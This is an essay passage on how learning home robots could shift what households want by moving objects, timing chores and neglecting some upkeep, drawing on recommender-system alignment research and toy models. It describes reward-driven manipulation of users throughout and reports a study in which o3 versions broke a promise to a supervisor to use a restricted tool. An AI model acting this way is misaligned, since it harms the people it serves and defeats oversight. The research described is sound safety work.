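# How home robots could change what people want by rearranging homes and routines

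## What induced preference shift means and what home robots can change

Induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by a system's actions. The phrase comes from research on recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products each user sees. Researchers worried that a system that learns from feedback could raise its score by changing what its users want instead of improving its recommendations. A home robot that learns from feedback could in principle do the same, and unlike a recommender system, it can also influence people by moving objects and doing chores.

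Suppose a woman drinks tea most mornings and coffee now and then. When her robot empties the dishwasher at night, it puts the teapot on a high shelf and leaves the coffee pods on the counter beside the machine. A month later, she drinks coffee most mornings.

Perhaps tea has become more work. Getting the teapot down takes a step stool and half a minute, and on a weekday that can be enough to make her choose coffee. An option's access cost is the time and effort a person needs to get or use it. It depends on the household's schedule and on the layout, meaning where the objects in the home are and how easy each is to reach. If access cost is the whole explanation, she likes tea and coffee as much as before, and she will make tea tomorrow if the teapot is back beside the kettle.

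Or she has formed a habit. After she has spent some weeks walking in and pushing a pod into the machine, seeing the kitchen prompts her to do it again before she considers her options. She might carry on for a while even with the teapot back in its old place.

Or she has come to like coffee more. If she were offered coffee and tea, equally near, in an unfamiliar kitchen, she would now take the coffee, where a month ago she would have taken the tea. Only this is a change of preference in the strict sense.

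Habit is easy to mistake for a new preference because it also outlasts the layout that produced it. But habit depends on the cues of a particular place and routine, and it can run against what the person likes. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers free popcorn, some of it fresh and some a week old. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, though they disliked the stale popcorn. The effect disappeared in a meeting room, and in the cinema when people had to eat with their non-dominant hand. So if someone drinks coffee for a month, and even keeps drinking it after the teapot comes down, that does not establish that their taste has changed.

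Habit can still turn into preference. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How Actions Create – Not Just Reveal – Preferences*, argued that people partly work out what they like by recalling what they did, and that they tend to forget the circumstances that made them do it. The tea drinker remembers drinking coffee for thirty mornings but forgets that the shelf influenced her, so she concludes that she prefers coffee and chooses it from then on.

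The distinction matters first for the robot's own estimates, because all three cases leave the same record of cups drunk. A system that infers preferences directly from choices will raise its estimate of her liking for coffee in every case and order more pods. That estimate is wrong if only access changed, but right if her liking changed, which the robot helped to cause. To do better, the system would need a choice model (an assumed rule that gives the probability of each choice from a person's preferences and the options on offer) that accounts for the effort of reaching the high shelf.

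The difference between access, habit and preference also affects the remedy. Moving a teapot fixes an access problem in seconds, but a habit takes longer to wear off, and it's unclear what "fixing" a new liking for coffee would mean or whether anyone should want to. A household can also lose out when no preference has changed. If a robot puts the teapot where someone with a bad shoulder can't reach it, that person still wants tea and doesn't get it, and a safeguard that checks only for changed preferences would miss the harm.

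### How a system learns from feedback

A learning robot picks each action using a rule called a policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward, and developers decide what goes into that number. For a feed, it might be clicks or minutes watched. For a home robot, the natural candidates are approval, such as a tap on a thumbs-up in an app, and corrections, which lower the reward when someone moves the teapot back or tells the robot to stop. Training then makes the actions that came before a higher reward more likely.

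Suppose the robot loses a point of reward each time someone corrects it. It shelves the teapot, the tea drinker takes it down again, and the reward drops. The reward can recover because the robot learns to put the teapot beside the kettle, as the developers intended. It can recover just as fully if, by the third week, the tea drinker has stopped bothering to move the teapot or stopped making tea. Training strengthens whatever behavior preceded a higher reward, so this can happen without the robot planning or wanting to manipulate anyone.

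How far ahead the reward looks makes a difference. A myopic policy, one that counts only the immediate reward of each action, gains nothing by sitting through three weeks of corrections for the sake of quiet afterwards. A policy that training scores on its total over several months might. (A myopic policy can still shift people's preferences. It just does so as a side effect.)

Recommender researchers encountered this problem as their systems began to optimise over longer periods. Many early systems ranked items by predicting the next click or rating. By about 2019, engineers at Google had published recommenders for YouTube trained with reinforcement learning, which can optimise reward over a sequence of actions. A recommender trained this way can learn to influence the user's future tastes. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximises clicks does well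 by making its users more predictable, because it can then more reliably pick items they will click. His argument is about incentives, and whether feeds in use have changed people in this way remains disputed. Later researchers estimated the effect on simulated users and proposed a penalty for it.

### Three physical means, compared with a feed

A robot that does housework can influence choices through where it puts things, when it does chores and takes in deliveries, and which activities it does the upkeep for. The teapot is an example of placement. The robot's timing matters if it vacuums the living room at seven in the evening, when somebody used to practise the violin there, or schedules the grocery delivery for Friday, so that Thursday's dinner comes out of the freezer. Upkeep has a less obvious influence. The robot might descale the coffee machine every week but never scrub the tea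 strainer, or keep the television corner clear but let laundry pile up on the piano. Every activity at home takes some preparation and cleaning, so a robot that does this work for one activity and not another makes the first one easier.

The table compares these means with a ranked feed. The entries follow from how homes and feeds work; they are not measurements.

| | How long it persists | Cost to undo | Whom it reaches | How visible it is |
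|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Until the next refresh, when the system ranks again | A search or a changed setting | Usually one account | The items are on screen; the ones left out are not |
| Object placement | Until someone moves the object | Lifting and carrying, again after every tidy-up | Everyone who uses the room | The object is in view, but its new place looks like ordinary tidying |
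| Timing of chores and deliveries | As long as the schedule runs, and longer if other plans settle around it | A changed setting, then an agreement with everyone whose day has adapted | Everyone at home at that hour | High for a noisy chore, low for a delivery day |
| Upkeep of some habits over others | Neglect accumulates | Hours of cleaning or repair, sometimes relearning a skill | Everyone who shares the activity | Low, because a chore left undone is not an event |

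The biggest difference between a home robot and a feed is that the robot's changes persist. A feed has to influence people again each time they open it, but if a robot puts a teapot on a high shelf, the teapot stays hard to reach while the robot is charging, or after the family has returned the robot.

A home robot's changes affect everyone in the household, whereas one user's clicks on a feed mostly shape that user's own page. If the coffee drinker taps approval each morning and the tea drinker never opens the app, the robot's reward rises as the coffee drinker's options improve and the tea drinker's get worse. Children and guests live with the same layout and may give no feedback at all.

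In some ways, though, the risk is lower in a home than in a feed. People who share a kitchen can see the same shelf and complain about it to each other, while two users of a feed can't easily find out how their pages differ. A robot also gets very little feedback to learn from. A large platform collects millions of reactions a day and can test small changes in ranking against each other, but a robot that tidies one kitchen once a night gets perhaps a handful. A single robot would take a very long time to find by chance a strategy that brings results only after weeks. A fleet that pools its data would take much less time, and makers of home robots do want to pool data.

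### The argument from social presence

Franklin and Ashton (2022) argued in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* that robots which adapt to people's preferences also change those preferences. Robots learn preferences either by watching what people do (revealed preferences) or by asking them, for example, to rank options (stated preferences). The robot then adapts its behaviour, which changes what the person does. Citing Ariely and Norton, Franklin and Ashton added that preferences are not fixed and that behaviour can come before a preference and create it. They therefore argued that an adaptive robot "can and will" change preferences, and that it might do so to serve its own objective, by making people easier to predict.

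They argue that robots differ from other technology because they have bodies, which people respond to socially. In one experiment they cite as support, people followed healthcare instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet. In another, people changed their answers to match those of a group of robots, and in a third, men were more likely to donate money to a robot presented as female.

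These findings about compliance, conformity and giving show robots influencing what people do during an encounter. They don't show whether anyone wanted something different a month later. Franklin and Ashton measured nothing themselves, and their examples involve robots that talk, gesture or just stand there. None involves a robot that moves someone's belongings.

Their conclusion that any change in behaviour a robot induces will result in new preferences is too strong. The woman who drinks coffee only because the teapot is out of reach has changed her behaviour but not her preference. It is much more plausible that such changes can result in new preferences, and this weaker claim doesn't depend on social presence. If behaviour can create preference, a shelf that changes behaviour can start the process as well as a persuasive voice can. The argument therefore extends to physical rearrangement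 more easily than their focus on social cues would suggest, but the evidence they gathered does not cover it.

### What home robots can do in late 2026

The best-known home robot on offer is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), priced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, and said that from the first day it would open the door for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. The statement also says owners can give it a list of chores, such as organising shelves and tidying, and set a time for each. For complex tasks the robot doesn't know, such as laundry, 1X's order page, *NEO*, offers scheduled sessions in which a company expert supervises it remotely.

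The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in 2026 that the first owners of 1X's NEO would get a robot able to do only basic jobs alone, and that cooking would be blocked entirely at first. In one early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold a garment, while a remote operator in a VR headset steered every movement. 1X started factory production in California at the end of April 2026. Employees had priority for robots made in the first weeks, and some American customers were due to receive theirs before the end of the year.

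Robots with narrower jobs do more by themselves. Memo, a robot from the American startup Sunday, spent several weeks of autumn 2026 in 20 homes that were new to it. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo carried out 121 folding tasks on 1,860 pieces of laundry and ran without remote control for 99.8% of the task time. The families were test users from a waiting list, and Memo only folded and sorted. Weave Robotics, by contrast, sells its wheeled robot, the Isaac 1, for $7,999. It folds laundry and tidies up, according to Popa (2026) in *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*.

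Of a home robot's abilities, tidying most directly affects layout. In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, that laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use. In September, the robotics company Figure published trials of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots gathered scattered objects into a basket, folded towels and put them away, and made beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable model not pretrained on Figure's human behaviour data. This was a research result, and Figure was not selling the robot to households.

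The physical means already exist in a limited form, and for now people hold most of the controls. NEO's owners set the chore schedule. Memo's users choose in an app how it should sort more than 20 types of garment into four piles, and the model takes those choices as input without retraining. This is learning from stated preferences, which leaves a robot little room to drift towards whatever its household will tolerate. 周 reported that families in the test couldn't at first tell what Memo would do next, and Sunday added a live display of its current task and progress.

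Upkeep is the exception because it needs no learning. A robot that folds laundry well but can't cook already makes some parts of domestic life less work than others, whatever the people in the house prefer. NEO can also suggest dishes from ingredients it recognises on the counter. If it had put the lentils in a cupboard the night before, it presumably wouldn't suggest dishes that use them.

Learning from households happens mostly at the company level. Sunday revised its product based on feedback from test families and released about one software update a week. SMARTmania reported that each session with a remote expert at 1X improves the model that every NEO runs on, though owners can refuse to share their data. When a session includes putting away the dishes, a 1X employee guides where the teapot goes, and that choice can become training data for robots in other people's kitchens.

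## Formal models of when a robot gains by changing a household

A robot that is better at making coffee than tea could score higher if its household drank less tea. To work out when training would favour that, we need a model in which people's preferences can change. The standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process (MDP), doesn't allow this. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed function that assigns a reward to each step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

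Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the single reward function with a family of them, one for each frame of mind a person might be in. They call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, and write it $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of external states. In a kitchen, the state would include where the teapot stands and whether it is clean.
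- $\Theta$ is the set of evaluative states the person can be in. A state $\theta$ covers anything internal to her that affects how she judges the robot's actions, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the robot.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next pair of external and evaluative states, given the current pair and the action.
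- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward that a person in state $\theta$ would assign to a step.

Because $T$ governs $\theta$ as well as $s$, an action can change the person's preferences as well as the pot's position. Each $R_\theta$ can also assign reward to steps that happen while she has a different $\theta$. The tea drinker can have a view today about what the robot should do next year if she prefers coffee by then, and next year she may disagree with that view.

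The effort of getting tea belongs in $S$, since a high shelf makes tea harder to get without changing how much she likes it. In practice, effort and preference are harder to separate. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about that person at that moment, and they concede that such techniques confuse preferences with moods, biases and appetite. For example, if someone who had just eaten breakfast didn't want another, a crude learner would record a new preference.

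Someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each step, even if the model treats $\theta$ as one more fact about the world and keeps a single reward function. That choice matters a great deal.

### The conspiracy example

In the main worked example, Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he rates a step where the system shows him conspiracy theories at −100 and a step where it does nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates them at 100 and −100 respectively.

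Suppose the system's objective adds up each step's reward as Bob judges it at the time:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. If the system always does nothing, its total reward is $10H$. If it always shows conspiracies, its reward is −100 on the first step, while Bob still objects, and 100 on every later step. Over two steps, the total is 0 for influence and 20 for inaction. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this "real-time reward" objective is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he didn't want that at the start.

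This is roughly the objective of a recommender trained on clicks over time, because each click reflects the user's preferences when he clicks. A home robot that learns from a daily thumbs-up would have roughly the same objective.

Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this pattern beyond Bob's particular numbers. It covers cases with two evaluative states, no randomness and no way back from the changed state to the original one. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, then influence is optimal over a long enough horizon. The reward lost in making the change is fixed, while the gain from a higher average keeps growing, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss.

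One natural response is to judge every step by the preferences the person started with, which means the system gains nothing by changing their mind but can lock those preferences in. This works if Bob starts in his natural state, because the best policy is then to leave him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again, over his objections. Periodic retraining may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in may express the same ones at the next survey.

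Serving someone's initial preferences can even mean pushing them away from those preferences. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant serving this ambition motivates him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he would have approved at the start.

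Even if the rewards in Bob's case are right, converting him is best only if his −100 and his later 100 are on the same scale. Philosophers dispute whether we can compare the satisfactions of one person's different selves in this way. Both selves could also exaggerate their scores. If natural Bob knew that the system would sum them, he could protect himself by reporting −10,000, and conspiracy-theorist Bob could respond by reporting 20,000.

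### Eight notions of alignment, and what goes wrong with each

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that might count as alignment with a person whose preferences change. This table lists the failures they identified, with household examples added as illustrations.

| Objective | A home equivalent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Add up approval day by day | Favours influence if the changed person approves of enough later steps |
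| Final reward | Judge the whole year by one review at the end | Ignores every earlier objection; with Bob, influence wins even over a single step |
| Initial reward | Judge every day by a questionnaire from the first week | Locks early preferences in or, as with Derek, leads away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | Judge each day by the preferences the person would have had without the robot | Gives up on improving those preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
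| Constrained real-time reward | Add up daily approval, but allow only policies that leave the course of preferences as it would have been | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Count only the immediate approval of each action | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Judge everything by one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the policy can still lead away from it |
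| ParetoUD | Allow only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

ParetoUD is their own proposal and the most careful of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Influence is fine under this rule, provided that the person before the change, the person after it and every other version she could become all agree it did no harm.

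Inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but often nothing else does. That seems right in Bob's case. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch when a digital trainer could nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, so ParetoUD forbids the nudge too. No objective that depends only on these numbers can permit the trainer's nudge and forbid the conspiracy theories in Bob's example.

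Each of the eight therefore either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be much use. Designers can build a system that rarely does anything, or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong. A robot that leaves running shoes by the door and one that puts the teapot out of reach may have the same mathematical description, though most people would want to treat them differently.

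### A kitchen robot that gets in the way

One of their additional examples involves physical access in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also enjoys the work itself, which gives her $\theta$ points for each onion she delivers and $1-\theta$ for each plate. Doing a task makes her like it more, so each onion moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1 and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

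The robot can block her access to the plates or the onions, but it can't persuade her of anything. She cares about the score too, so she will do whichever job she can still do.

Say she starts out enjoying only plates, so $\theta = 0$. Each soup gives her one plate to enjoy, whereas someone who enjoyed only onions would get three onions. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore gains by blocking the plates until she gives up and carries onions. Under initial reward, it instead gains by keeping her away from onions, even when an onion would raise the score, because delivering one would take her to $\theta = ½$ and she would then spend time on onions, which her original self doesn't value. Carroll and colleagues reasoned through these scenarios rather than observing them in a trained robot. The scenarios show that the argument about feeds also applies to a machine that can influence someone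 only by getting in the way.

### The teapot in numbers

In the Overcooked example, the robot tries to maximise the person's own reward. A commercial robot would more likely try to maximise some measure of its own success. The following model uses invented numbers and gives the tea drinker a robot of this kind.

Each morning she sets out either the teapot or a coffee pod, and the robot makes the drink. Her choice model is

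$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{e^{u_{\text{tea}} - c_{\text{tea}}}}{e^{u_{\text{tea}} - c_{\text{tea}}} + e^{u_{\text{coffee}} - c_{\text{coffee}}}}$$

where $u$ is the utility of a drink to her and $c$ its access cost. In words, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(utility minus access cost), so she usually picks the option that is better on balance, but not always. Systems that learn rewards from people use this kind of rule more than any other, though Carroll and colleagues call it clearly wrong as a description of people. It's good enough to show the structure of the problem.

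Tea has utility 2 and coffee has utility 1. The robot makes tea properly in 40% of attempts and pod coffee properly in 95%. Coffee's access cost is zero throughout.

| | Utility of tea | Utility of coffee | Access cost of tea | Mornings with tea | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot beside the kettle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Teapot on the high shelf | 2 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 0.80 |
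| Still on the shelf, after habit has moved her utilities | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 8% | 0.91 |
| Back beside the kettle | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 38% | 0.74 |

The shelf alone cuts tea from 73% of mornings to 27% without changing her preferences, so if the pot came down at that point, tea would return to 73%. Later, months of coffee shift her utilities to 1.5 for tea and 2 for coffee, and tea falls to 8%. Putting the pot back now raises tea to only 38%. This is a restored-layout test, which puts a home back to an earlier layout to see whether people's earlier choices return. The remaining gap of 35 percentage points is due to the change in her preferences.

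(The model has no separate term for habit, so habit and a real liking for coffee would both show up as changed utilities.)

The robot's success rate rises by 0.36, and 0.25 of that comes from the shelf before her preferences change. Assuming that her preferences changed first would give a different split, but in this example they changed only because the shelf came first. A penalty on preference change alone would leave most of the robot's gain in place.

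*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research relevant to the second step, from behaviour to preference. It concludes that choices change later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. On that evidence, the shelf would affect someone who was never sure about tea more than someone who orders leaves from a specialist. The paper also stresses that people have preferences in layers, from momentary wants to identity and values. A single utility for tea doesn't distinguish between these layers. For example, a woman who drinks tea because her grandmother did might start drinking coffee on weekday mornings and still think of herself as a tea drinker.

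The model also reproduces the disagreement between Bob's two selves. By her original utilities, her average utility per morning, minus access cost, is 1.73 with the pot at hand and 0.92 after the shelf has changed her preferences. By her later utilities, the averages are 1.63 and 1.81, so her later self would approve of what the robot did. ParetoUD would still rule out the shelf if inaction means leaving the pot by the kettle, because her original, tea-drinking self objects.

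Suppose now that she complains about the shelved pot every morning she makes tea, and that each complaint takes two points from the robot. Its average drops from 0.55 points a morning to 0.26. If her utilities shift after 30 mornings, she then rarely makes tea or complains, and the average rises to 0.76. The robot makes up its early losses about 41 mornings after the shift, so shelving the pot lowers its total reward over one month but raises it over three. As with Bob, the robot gains only because her preferences change.

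The tea drinker could also look ahead herself and keep making tea to change how the robot behaves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who try to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. Some content tempts them to stay longer than they would like. If the tempting item holds a user for twenty minutes and the one she values more holds her for ten, she has to refuse the tempting item more than half the time before the algorithm gains by offering the other. Each refusal leaves her worse off in the moment, so it's worthwhile only if she cares about a long enough future. Users who look far enough ahead get the algorithm to serve their interests, and the others end up serving its objective. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, reduces how far ahead they need to look. Shirali assumes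 that interests stay fixed during a session. Steering could be harder in the home, because the tea drinker's wish to protest may fade along with her taste for tea.

### Conditions for the incentive

In the teapot model, the robot's success rate equals $0.95 - 0.55 \times P(\text{tea})$. The 0.55 is the gap between its success rates with pods and with tea (the initial success rate is also 0.55, by coincidence). If the robot made both drinks equally well, it would gain nothing from changing her choice. Unequal skill is a safe assumption for present robots, which fold laundry far better than they cook. Learning to make tea with 95% success would improve the robot's overall rate more than moving the teapot to any shelf could, because the rate would then be 0.95 whichever drink she chose. The danger arises when moving the teapot is easier for the robot than learning to make better tea.

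The robot's actions must also alter access. Any robot that puts things away does this already, if only in a small way.

It's much less clear that present robots have a reward that counts later approval. The robot shelves the pot at night, and she picks a drink in the morning, so the reward has to reach at least to breakfast, and in the version with complaints it has to reach past the second month. The learning that 1X and Sunday have described relies on remote experts and test families. A robot that learns to copy an expert has no reward that goes up when its household gives up tea. That would change if a maker trained its robots on satisfaction scores over weeks. (A short horizon would remove this incentive, though not every kind of influence.)

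The other doubtful condition is that the robot finds the strategy, through exploration or planning. Even in the easy version, where the shelf immediately raises success from 0.55 to 0.80, a robot would need about fifty mornings with the pot in each place to detect the difference by the usual standards for a trial (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). That's over three months for one object in one kitchen, and a kitchen holds hundreds. A fleet of a thousand robots that pooled its data could gather as many observations in one morning. A planner with a model in which people use what's within reach could also predict the shelf's effect without trial and error, if something in its training rewarded it for doing so.

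### Incentives that a learner may never find

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already noticed this gap between having an incentive and acting on it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied algorithms that can do better either by predicting users well or by changing users to make them easier to predict. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

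They built small environments to test which algorithms reveal such incentives. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round and takes a full point off the next. The agent's objective counts only the current round, so it should defect every time, and ordinary learning algorithms did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, the agents often started to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later, although their objective hadn't changed. Learners that happened to cooperate ended up scoring higher, so the outer loop copied them.

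Even without the outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled into cooperating on 80–90% of moves in three of five runs. This happened because its current and previous moves tended to match, so its estimate of the current move's value included the benefits of both.

They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones. Population-based training made the system more accurate and also made users' interests drift faster and further. But the extra drift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training. They built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so it doesn't show how easily real people change, but it does support the idea that stronger learners find incentives that weak ones miss.

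For home robots, the outer loop is more worrying. A company could give every robot a strictly myopic objective, ship several versions of the software and keep the one with the best ratings after three months. If one version happened to put teapots on high shelves, and this changed the household in ways that raised its ratings, the company would tend to keep that version even though no individual robot had learned to seek those changes. No source shows a robot maker doing this, but companies commonly choose between software versions by their results.

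Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't collect the later benefits of its own actions. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in the small tests but didn't work well in the simulated recommender.

### Whether trained systems act on what they believe earns reward

More recent evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training teaches a model to pursue what the grader rewards over what its developers or users want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one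 copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership wanted the task finished.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't complete the task without it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So by the end of training, what the model believed about its grader had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise.

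That is relevant to the last condition for the home because it suggests that more reinforcement learning can make a system respond to the source of its reward itself. A robot with the same tendency might work to get a thumbs-up rather than to do what the family asked. But the language model in these tests could only follow its grader's preferences or not. It had no way to change them, which is what the robot with the teapot would be doing.

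The result may not hold for every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

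## Simulated recommender systems: estimating and penalising preference shift

Unlike the language models that Højmark and colleagues tested, a recommender can change the people who judge it, because it decides what they see next. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this with users whose preferences they knew exactly. They wanted to show that, before releasing a recommender, a company could forecast how it would shift people's preferences and train it to avoid shifts that nobody had reason to trust.

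### Inferring preferences from choices

In their model, a user's preferences at time $t$ are a vector $u_t$, a list of numbers, and each item of content is a vector $x$ of the same length. The user gets value $u_t^\top x$ from an item, which the researchers call engagement. It is large when the two vectors point the same way. The recommender never observes $u_t$, only the slate $s_t$ (the selection of content it showed) and the item $x_t$ that the user picked.

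Getting from picks to preferences takes a choice model. Carroll and colleagues assumed a logit rule, from the same family as the rule in the teapot example:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$$

The factor $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate that this type of item takes up, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks what she likes. When $\beta$ is zero, she picks each type in proportion to its share of the slate, and when $\beta$ is high, she nearly always picks the item she likes best. An item type's share of the slate affects her choices much as access cost does in a kitchen. Halving the share has the same effect as adding about 0.69 to the access cost.

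The researchers then trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on records of past slates and picks. Given a user's history, the network estimates a probability for each possible value of her current preferences, $u_t$. Nobody could check these probabilities directly on a real platform, so training combines them with the next slate, uses the choice model to predict her next pick, and corrects the network when the prediction is poor. To predict well over whole histories, the network has to learn how slates change preferences without being given a formula.

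The program forecasts the effect of a new policy one step at a time. The network estimates the user's preferences from her history, the new policy produces a slate, and the program draws a simulated choice from it. The program then adds the slate and the choice to her history as if they were real, and repeats the process. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how her preferences would change.

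A forecast that starts from users' current preferences has the old recommender's influence built into its baseline. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained one network to infer a user's original preferences from their later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. Together, the networks estimate what the user would now prefer if the platform had used that recommender from the start.

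### Safe shifts and the penalty

We can't tell from a forecast which preference shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define bad shifts. They chose a few shifts that they somewhat trusted, which they called "safe shifts", and treated large departures from them as suspect.

One safe shift is no shift at all, which makes the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, the reference point. The researchers describe this as very crude, since people also change their minds for good reasons. The other safe shift is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are how someone's preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content, with no feed choosing for her. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers used the preferences she would develop with a recommender that picks at random.

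To measure how far a policy $\pi$ takes users from a safe shift, they defined

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

$D$ is the value of the items a user picked under $\pi$, judged by her current preferences, minus their value judged by the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. Suppose a feed turns a gardener into a boxing fan. She now places a high value on the boxing videos she picks, but she would have placed little value on them under the safe shift, so $D$ is large.

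Unlike an ordinary distance, $D$ can be negative if her picks would have pleased the other version of her more. It can also be zero when her preferences have changed a great deal, because an item halfway between two tastes has the same value for both.

The penalised objective subtracts two of these terms from total engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ for initial preferences and $\nu_2$ for natural ones. Both terms contain engagement themselves, so if the weights add up to less than 1, the objective simplifies, apart from its overall scale, to

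$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1' (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_0 + \nu_2' (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

where $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for her preferences under the random recommender. In the experiments, $\nu_1'$ and $\nu_2'$ were both 1, which corresponds to original weights of one third each. The policy then has to please three versions of the user equally: as she is, as she was at the start, and as a random feed would have left her.

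### The simulated users

To keep the results easy to read, the researchers represented preferences and items as two-dimensional vectors of length 1. Each preference is therefore a direction on a circle, and engagement depends only on the angle between the preference and the item. All users' preferences started near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

The researchers also made users' consistency, $\beta$, vary around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Users near a peak choose less randomly, so the same content produces more engagement. By the choice rule above, a user at 80° with an evenly mixed feed averages about 0.45 points of engagement per pick, and a user at 270° averages 0.86. A recommender that plans ahead therefore gains by moving users to 270°, more than a third of the way round the circle from where they began. This builds in the argument that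 predictable users are easier to serve, which Stuart Russell, a co-author of the study, made in *Human Compatible*.

Carroll and colleagues modelled preference change by adapting an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences and lean towards convenient ones. Their simulated users expect future slates to resemble the most common content in the current slate, and they drift towards tastes that such slates would satisfy. For example, a user shown mostly boxing expects more boxing and so drifts towards liking it.

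The dataset contained 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. The researchers trained their networks on 7,500 of them and kept the rest for checking. They then used reinforcement learning to train some recommenders to be myopic and others to maximise their score over the whole interaction.

### What the penalty changed

The first set of recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, as if a company had experimented on its own users. The scores are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

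| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
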